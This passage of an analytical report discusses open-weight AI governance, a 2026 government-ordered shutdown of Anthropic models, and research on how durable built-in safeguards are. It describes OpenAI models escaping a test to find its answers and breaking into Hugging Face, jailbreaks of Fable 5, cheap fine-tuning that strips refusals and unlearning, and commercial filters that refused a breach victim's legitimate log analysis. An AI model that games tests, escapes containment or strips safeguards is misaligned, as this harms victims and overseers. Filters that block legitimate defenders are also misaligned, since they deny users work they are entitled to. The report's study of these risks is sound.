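- **Red:** the developer suspends or postpones the release.

The framework for open-weight models differs most from the general framework in the yellow zone, which covers moderately dangerous models. Under the general framework, a developer can manage such a model with identity checks, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of how customers use it. Tse and colleagues find that all three depend on controlling access to the model, so publishing the weights removes them. Their alternatives mostly involve delaying publication of the weights, so the open-weight framework also relies on control in this zone.

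That makes it important to know what should change before a yellow model's weights become public. A delay gives defenders time to repair software and testers time to discover that the model is safer, or more dangerous, than it seemed. If neither happens, the delay only postpones the harm, because waiting doesn't make the model less capable or reduce the number of people who will be able to misuse it. Tse and colleagues cite the release of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai first tested with vetted partners, as an example of the gradual approach.

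If new evidence moves a model into the red zone after its release, the developer has to rely on others to act, such as websites that host copies. Most of the work in the last two stages, mitigation and governance, is therefore done either before release or by others. Tse and colleagues favour removing hazardous material from the training data, because fine-tuning can't reactivate knowledge the model never had, though people can still supply that knowledge in a prompt. They expect websites and hosting companies to take over customer checks and monitoring. They leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model and causes harm.

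### One model, closed and open

The framework treats the same weights differently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a developer's model can break into a medium-sized company's network. It succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts with its safeguards on, 8 of 20 without them, and 11 of 20 after a skilled team has fine-tuned it for hacking.

| Dimension | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | One service, with filters and records of use | Any suitable machine, with whatever protections its owner chooses |
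| Threat source | Customers who have passed identity checks | Anyone, including people using copies that others have altered |
| Enabling capability | 1 success in 20 | 11 successes in 20 |
| Societal resilience | Many companies are slow to repair known flaws | The same, but defenders can also adapt the model and run it themselves |

If the model is closed, it might fall in the yellow zone of the general framework, and the developer could sell it with identity checks, filters and monitoring. The same model would have none of those protections if it were open. The developer would at least have to postpone the release, and would have to suspend it if attacks of this kind crossed a red line. If most companies were repairing flaws within days a year later, the model could move to a safer zone without any change to its weights.

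Some of the difference between the two columns comes from how Tse and colleagues measure ability. They assess a closed model with its safeguards on, and an open model with its safeguards off and after fine-tuning. OpenAI tests its closed models with almost no refusals and judges the safeguards separately. Under OpenAI's method, the closed model in the example would score at least 8 out of 20, and most of the difference would appear in its protections instead. This method seems safer because a closed model's safeguards can fail, and anyone who stole the weights could remove them.

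### The risk the framework leaves out

Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from the risks they identify. OpenAI uses that term for the danger that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this danger worse than a closed release does, and that they will add the risk if such evidence appears. They leave out systemic risks for the same reason.

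This argument has some merit. A model's tendency to ignore instructions comes from its training, regardless of who has the weights. Openness also helps researchers look for such tendencies, since some methods require direct access to the weights. The model that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased model on OpenAI's own systems, so a company can lose control of a model it has never published.

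OpenAI's response to the fault is evidence that control of the weights helps security, because the company could pause some of its training and make monitoring compulsory. If a similar fault appeared in an open-weight model, each person running a copy would have to notice it and decide what to do. OpenAI's other defences against a misaligned model include a second AI that supervises the model's actions, human approval for some steps, and limits on internet access. Users of a downloaded model can leave out all of these, and some will do so to save time or money.

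The framework's own list of accidents supports this. If harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, it might also weaken its willingness to accept correction or to stop when told. This is plausible but unproven. But Tse and colleagues ask for wider safety margins elsewhere because a release is irreversible and its effects are uncertain. For loss of control, they wait for evidence, which may arrive only after the models it concerns are public.

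The red lines that Tse and colleagues take from the general framework do include loss of control, so a model that crossed that line shouldn't be released. They also want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's reasoning, in case it conceals harmful intentions. But they don't analyze how publication changes the risk, so a developer following their framework has no guidance on whether to set the loss-of-control red line lower for an open release, as it would for hacking.

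Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which is known for publishing weights and would find some models harder to release if loss of control counted against them. That doesn't show that commercial interest caused the omission. Concordia AI, which describes itself as independent, supplied the other five contributors, and parts of the framework would constrain Z.ai, especially the lower thresholds and the suspension of red-zone releases. The framework's use of GLM-5.3 as a good example deserves more caution, because Z.ai was judging its own release and Anthropic's testers had found that model's safeguards easy to get round. The framework consists of recommendations, so Z.ai can decide how far to follow it with its next model.

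## What withdrawing a model protects and what it breaks

The protections that open-weight developers lack all depend on the power to change a model's service or end it, which belongs to whoever holds the weights. The third premise of the argument from control to safety is that the holder can see misuse and stop it. The fourth is that being able to stop a model makes users and society resilient. Two events in the summer of 2026 tested these premises. The American government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models, and a company under attack found that closed models wouldn't help it investigate.

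### Three kinds of resilience

A developer, its users and society each need a different kind of resilience. A developer needs to contain misuse, for example by banning an attacker, retraining a filter or withdrawing the model. Users need to keep working when a model fails or disappears. Society needs to absorb the harm that gets through, which depends partly on how fast companies fix their software.

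Keeping a model's weights private helps a developer contain misuse, but withdrawing the model to stop one attacker also cuts off every hospital that uses it. The effect on society depends on whether attackers can get the same ability elsewhere and whether defenders were relying on the model. If users have downloaded the weights, they can keep working whatever the developer does, but the developer can't contain misuse.

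The fourth premise treats these three kinds of resilience as one. They coincided when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, because the company replaced a faulty version with a working one and nobody lost the service, but they did not coincide in June 2026.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had used, which blocked dangerous requests about computer security but also many harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

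Testers soon found ways round Fable's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies of AISI, whose team got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the team's jailbreak sometimes worked for multi-step attacks. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found another method, and Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury Secretary about it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, says the administration then asked Amodei to fix the flaw or take Fable 5 down, and that he declined.

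At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that it had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street, an American think tank. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

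Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no details and didn't mention the jailbreak, which officials described to Anthropic only orally. Sacks said publicly that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

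Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when the company later gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

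If Anthropic is right that the ability Amazon's researchers found was also available elsewhere, the shutdown didn't keep it from attackers. But Anthropic was testing its own product. It also compared models only on Amazon's findings, and AISI's jailbreak, which sometimes allowed several malicious steps in a row, sounds more serious.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government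 earlier access to future models for testing and to report serious jailbreaks to it quickly.

### Whether using a model is exporting it

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence because its goods might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

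Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order's legality therefore depends on what, if anything, Anthropic releases when it answers a prompt. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities.

| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty for the government |
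|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with the file | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Users who obtain such answers | The order named whole models, not kinds of answer |
| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | The department has long treated remote use of software as a service |

The order depended on the last of these counting as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that people who use software in the cloud without downloading it aren't receiving an export. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, cautions that these opinions depend on the facts of each case and don't cover every kind of cloud computing. The House seems to have thought export law didn't cover remote use, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to it.

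The government could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can also, with difficulty, work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. The millions of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies show that distillation is more practical than this analogy implies. But those exchanges were part of organised campaigns, which hardly justify treating every foreigner's question as an export.

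On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted it a week later. Mayer Brown warns that if the department has this power, any company that offers AI over the internet could receive a similar letter.

### What the shutdown shows about control

The shutdown is good evidence that a developer can recall a closed model. Within a few hours, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from what it said were hundreds of millions of people.

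The Fable case is much weaker evidence that holders can see misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to harm. The government published no evidence of harm either. Anthropic and the government were arguing about what a jailbreak might allow, which monitoring can't settle.

The recall was also far broader than the order. Lutnick wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic had to exclude Americans as well because it had never needed to know its customers' nationality. A developer can block a particular group of users only if it has collected the information that identifies them.

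The government, not the developer, decided to withdraw Fable 5. People who think the model was dangerous can see this as an advantage of closed models, since the government could overrule a reluctant company. Others suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. He also quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as so dangerous. The government could have forced the recall just as easily whether its motive was good or bad. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards for such orders, and Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism.

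The shutdown exposed a single point of failure for users, a part whose failure stops everything that depends on it. Fable's customers all depended on Anthropic, which depended on the government's permission. An account with a second American company might not have helped, because the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*).

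The damage from losing access to Fable 5 is hard to estimate. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight during vital research, but the press reports don't describe any work that failed as a result. The model had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have come to rely on it, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8. Withdrawing a model that people had used for a year, or all of a company's models at once, would probably do more damage.

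The withdrawal may also have left society less protected, because attackers could keep using open-weight models while the defenders in Project Glasswing were without Mythos 5 for two weeks. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised that customers anywhere could download it, and a Japanese laboratory promoted its model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. The marketing may have been, but Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the shutdown. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have had other causes, such as price, because the shutdown came late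 in the period.

### Closed models that refused a victim

In July, the OpenAI models that escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models were looking for the test's answers, and that it had reduced their refusals to measure their hacking ability. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a program that fetched software packages for them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. The intruder uploaded a dataset that made one of the company's servers run its code, then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. Staff had to go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had done, and they wanted AI models to help.

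Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running it on the company's own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

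Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, so it had a reason to publicise this. But it also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before an attack happens.

Closed models could also have done the job if their providers had known who was asking. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the obstacle was the provider's inability to check where the logs came from and who was analysing them. OpenMined develops technology for such checks, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation is supported by OpenAI's later decision to admit Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. The programme helps only defenders who are approved before they need it,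 so a small company that has never heard of it will still face the ordinary filters during an attack.

OpenAI's failure to monitor its own models counts against the third premise, and so do the refusals, because the providers mistook defence for misuse. But once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could deactivate the unreleased model, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access.

### The open letter, the Alliance and Amodei's reply

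On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend even though they mostly sell closed models, and Anthropic didn't sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The following Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develops and shares open cybersecurity tools. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not among its founding members. The companies in this debate have commercial interests in it, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run.

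Amodei replied to the letter in a July statement for Anthropic, and the two sides disagree less than the list of signatures suggests. They don't disagree about the first premise, that every model is either held or public. The alliance's founders say in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that the world needs both open and closed models, and that security depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions and logs. Amodei wants the same safety tests for both kinds.

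The signatories assume that attackers already have advanced AI from other sources, so defenders need models of similar strength. Amodei accepts that Chinese developers can get within a few months of American ones, but he thinks governments can widen the gap by restricting chip sales and cracking down on distillation. He worries most about an authoritarian government secretly training a model for its own army, a danger that doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes weights.

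The signatories also agree with the other side that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, which matters for the third premise. They concede that modified versions are hard to trace, but answer that closed models can fail too, in ways that outsiders can't detect. When Hugging Face was breached, for example, the company published its account on 16 July without knowing whose models had attacked it, and found out only when OpenAI came forward.

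The signatories and Amodei disagree most about the fourth premise. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that openness lets many more people find and repair weaknesses. Amodei agrees that open weights give customers more control, but doubts that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy. A defence would take years, even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. Amodei's own company had been a single point of failure the month before, but he doesn't respond to that part of the signatories' argument.

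Each side argues from the field that supports its case. In computer security, a defender can use a model to find a flaw and write a repair, which protects everyone who installs it. In biology, a defense such as a vaccine can't be distributed by download. So the signatories may well be right about hacking and Amodei right about biology, which is awkward for developers because the same weights can contain both abilities.

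The Alliance also gives GLM-5.2 a larger role in the response to the Hugging Face breach than Hugging Face did. Its founders write that the model helped contain the intrusion, but Hugging Face describes using it to analyse the logs. Hugging Face removed the intruder by closing the flaws, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. The incident shows that strict filters can hinder defenders, but not that this harm outweighs the benefit, because the filters that blocked Hugging Face also block many criminals. Amodei would leave such questions to tests before release. Tests can measure what a model can do, but they are worse at predicting whether attackers or defenders will make more use of it.

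### A downloaded copy as a fallback

A company that wants protection against another shutdown can keep an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face recommends. Neither the developer nor a government can switch that copy off remotely. But the copy has three weaknesses that a hosted model lacks or has to a lesser degree.

A copy doesn't update itself, so its owner has to hear about a fault, find a corrected version if there is one, test it and install it. The copy also falls further behind newer models over time. If open-weight models are about five months behind closed ones at hacking, as AISI found in December, a year-old copy may be 17 months behind. It could still be good enough to read logs, but not to find flaws before an attacker with a newer model does.

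To stay current, the owner needs developers, mostly Chinese ones, to keep publishing. By July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging policy with three levels. Developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

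On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), by the American think tank CNAS, describes a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. The draft covers running restricted models on foreign servers but not using them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A complete halt to exports looks unlikely for now. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

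The Chinese draft is close to the reverse of the American order in June. Lutnick cut off foreigners' use of a hosted service, while the Chinese government would leave hosted services alone and control the transfer of the model itself. A hospital in a third country could therefore lose an American service overnight, whereas it could keep its copy of a Chinese model but never receive the next one. Losing access to new models is slower and leaves time to prepare, but it can still be serious. An article in Lawfare suggests this by comparing open weights with the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia, which needed years and a rival supplier to regain some bargaining power over a network it could no longer do without.

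The last weakness is that many organisations may choose the same fallback. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, but few people were paid to maintain it. Technology companies funded its maintenance after the crisis, but never enough, according to sarahbmyers in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*. A popular open-weight model could become a similar single point of failure, because an attacker can test a misleading prompt on a private copy and then use it against every product built on the model.

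Repairs would probably be harder than they were for Heartbleed. Websites could install a corrected version of OpenSSL, but companies that have fine-tuned a model can't swap in new weights without repeating their own training. Keeping a second model from a different developer reduces the danger of losing everything at once but doesn't remove it, because, as OpenMined notes, models that companies built independently still tend to share weaknesses.

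## Safeguards inside the weights and how well they survive tampering

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whether a company keeping it as a fallback or a criminal, gets only the protections built into the file. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, try to erase dangerous knowledge it has already learned, or keep that knowledge out from the start. Researchers have made these safeguards more durable since 2024, mostly by starting earlier in training. But on the research models tested so far, undoing even the more durable safeguards would cost an attacker who already had suitable data less than $100 in computing power.

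### What durability means

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if removing it by changing the weights is impossible or much harder. They compare this to the rating of safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know but doesn't mean that nobody can open it.

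Undoing a safeguard in a model's weights takes data, computing power and skill. Someone who wants to restore a missing ability needs text that teaches it, chips to train on, and enough experience to notice when the training is going wrong. A safeguard may take little computing power to undo but a lot of data, so a single figure for its durability can be misleading.

No safeguard can survive unlimited retraining, because fine-tuning changes the weights in the same way as the original training and can reverse what the developer did. The strongest possible safeguard would cost as much to remove as training a comparable model from scratch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore excludes attackers who could pay for a large part of the original training, since they could build their own model without safeguards. The practical limit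 is often lower, because an attacker can switch to another open-weight model with the same ability and weaker protection.

A durable safeguard can delay misuse and reduce the number of people able to remove it. But once one attacker removes it and shares the altered file, others can download that file without repeating the work.

### The gap between a safeguarded and a stripped model

Most developers of open-weight models rely on training them to refuse dangerous requests, which fine-tuning undoes quickly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of removing such safeguards in two families of models, Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). It multiplies a model's score on a test of weapons-related knowledge by the share of dangerous requests the model complies with. The safety gap is the change in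 this product when the safeguards are removed.

On the biology questions, the smallest Llama model scored about 55% and the largest about 85%, and removing safeguards hardly changed these scores. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95%, multiplying score by compliance rate would give 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards on, this product stayed below 0.05 for most models, whatever their size.

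The gap therefore widens as models grow, because larger models contain more knowledge and refusals only hide it. A developer that tests only the finished product could conclude that its new model is no more dangerous than a much smaller one. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way the following month.

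The measure is rough because its knowledge questions are harmless, and a model that answers them well may do worse on dangerous ones. In that case, the measure overstates the danger. Removing safeguards can also damage a model. One method lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. Another had almost no effect on quality, so an attacker won't necessarily end up with a worse model.

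### Unlearning and training against tampering

Refusals leave hazardous knowledge in the model, so researchers have tried to remove it through unlearning. The developer trains a finished model on hazardous text to push it towards wrong answers or scramble its internal activity, and also trains it on ordinary text to try to keep it otherwise unchanged.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested two such methods, RMU and LLMU, and their own method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), on Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives average scores over 26 fine-tuning attacks meant to restore knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

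| Safeguard | Hazardous biology before tampering | Hazardous biology after tampering | Other subjects before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| Unlearning (LLMU) | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Both unlearning methods looked successful until fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge. This suggests that the methods had mainly stopped the model from using that knowledge. Qi and colleagues also found that "unlearned" information was often still in the model and easy to recover.

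TAR rehearses the attack during training. The developer repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model on hazardous text, checks how much ability the attack restored, and shifts the original weights so that a similar attack would restore less. The training algorithm tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[L_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many attacks. L_tamper is high when the attack has restored hazardous ability, and L_retain is high when the model has become worse at ordinary text. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the two aims.

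The choice of L_tamper affects how long the resistance lasts. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's errors, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. They got lasting resistance by instead making the attacked model uncertain about every next word.

Averaged over biology, chemistry and computer security, this resistance lowered the model's scores on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer that wants people to choose its model. TAR did less to protect refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

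Qi and colleagues then repeated some of the tests on TAR and on a similar method, RepNoise. They used only the kinds of attack that the methods' inventors had said the methods could resist, but changed small details. Running the same attack several times with the training examples in a different random order was sometimes enough to break either defence. An average such as the 35.2% in the table can hide these failures, and an attacker who can try five times needs only one success. Qi and colleagues accept that the methods may still make tampering harder for some attackers. They mainly object that the original tests made the safeguards look more durable than they were.

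Some attackers don't need to change the weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) took models with defences against fine-tuning and tried well-known attacks that don't involve it. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on three standard tests. The defences relied on the assumption that an attacker would have to teach the model harmful material, but the models had already learned much of this material in their original training.

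### Removing hazardous material from the training data

A model that was never trained on text about a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about hazardous biology.

Their filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of technical terms that a language model picked out of 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the first stage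 flagged, 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final part. The team accepted losing harmless documents to avoid missing hazardous ones.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the biology test, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, often far fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly disabled a safeguard that the team had added to an unfiltered model after training. Filtering therefore benefits a hospital or software company that might otherwise remove a protection by accident when fine-tuning a model.

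Filtering doesn't help if a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each one. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen subjects, made them do worse, as the team intended. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The team chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary, so the test shows only that a filtered model can find an answer in a text it is given. It didn't test whether the model could guide somebody through months of laboratory work, which is much harder.

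Casper overstated the safeguard's durability when he said, in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that one of the original study's longest attacks took about ten hours on a single H200 chip and would cost about $50. They conclude that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for under $100. Several of them work at AISI, which also took part in the original study.

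In the more cautious conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that 10,000 steps isn't a large amount in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good data may be harder to get. The test questions and documents they used cost their makers over $200,000, and were only a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous material. An attacker wouldn't need the test questions, but might still have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find an expert to help. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the hazardous text is to find, since collecting it from published papers would be mostly tedious.

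### Whether larger models are easier to protect

The Deep Ignorance models are small by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. Three studies from 2026 examined how the effects of filtering change as models grow, but none used a model with more than 3 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so that a biology textbook could stay in without its medical passages. They used medicine as a substitute for a dangerous subject because small models are too weak to show dangerous abilities. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.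 Both effects grew with model size.

They also answered a common worry about filtering, that a model may need to know about a danger to refuse to help with it. In their tests, models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

The figure of 7,000 describes how much less a model learned, not how hard it is to teach the model later. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured that difficulty, again with medicine as the substitute. It counted how many tokens of medical articles each filtered model needed before it could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models of about 1 billion parameters.

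| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Token filtering, which had looked strong in the earlier study, only doubled the amount of fine-tuning needed. Glarou and Jaggi developed the method in the last row, DETER. They filter the data and train as usual on what remains, but after every 50 steps they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they removed. This reduced general ability only slightly, though the model became somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times in their smallest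 model to 20 times in their largest.

Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model read in training. At the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume, an H100 chip could process them in under a minute. The recovery wasn't complete, since the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than a filtered one after a longer attack. But even with a twentyfold increase, the attack takes very little compute, and the method's value will depend on whether the advantage keeps growing in much larger models.

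Developers usually publish the weights of models that read protein sequences, and filtering the training data is already their preferred safeguard. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Maiwald and colleagues tested this approach by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering hurt the larger models more. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

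Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost at most $79 for the largest model. By a rough calculation from the published figures, recovery took 0.1 to 0.2% of the original training effort in a model with 150 million parameters and 0.25 to 0.4% in one with 3 billion. If 0.4% also applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, undoing the filter would cost $400,000, which would stop most individuals but not a government or a rich criminal group. Nobody has tested this, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the share falls as models get larger. Suitable protein data would be easy to get because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard on its own and that societies may also need to control access to the data.

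### Parts of a model that a developer can withhold

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second model on the full data for them, but that would mean paying for training twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose training one model with removable parts. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The output of a layer is then

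h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, Eᵢ is the main part of the layer or one of its modules, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The main part is always on.

When the model trains on a virology paper, its main part and its virology module process the text together. The algorithm always adjusts the module but adjusts the main part only some of the time, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the algorithm adjusts the main part and occasionally switches on a module at random, so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, leaving a model that knows little virology.

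Roland and colleagues built an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as training a separate model on filtered data, and training the five versions they wanted took as much compute as training one. The pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, did much better than filtering when only some of the sensitive documents were labeled, as is usual with text from the internet.

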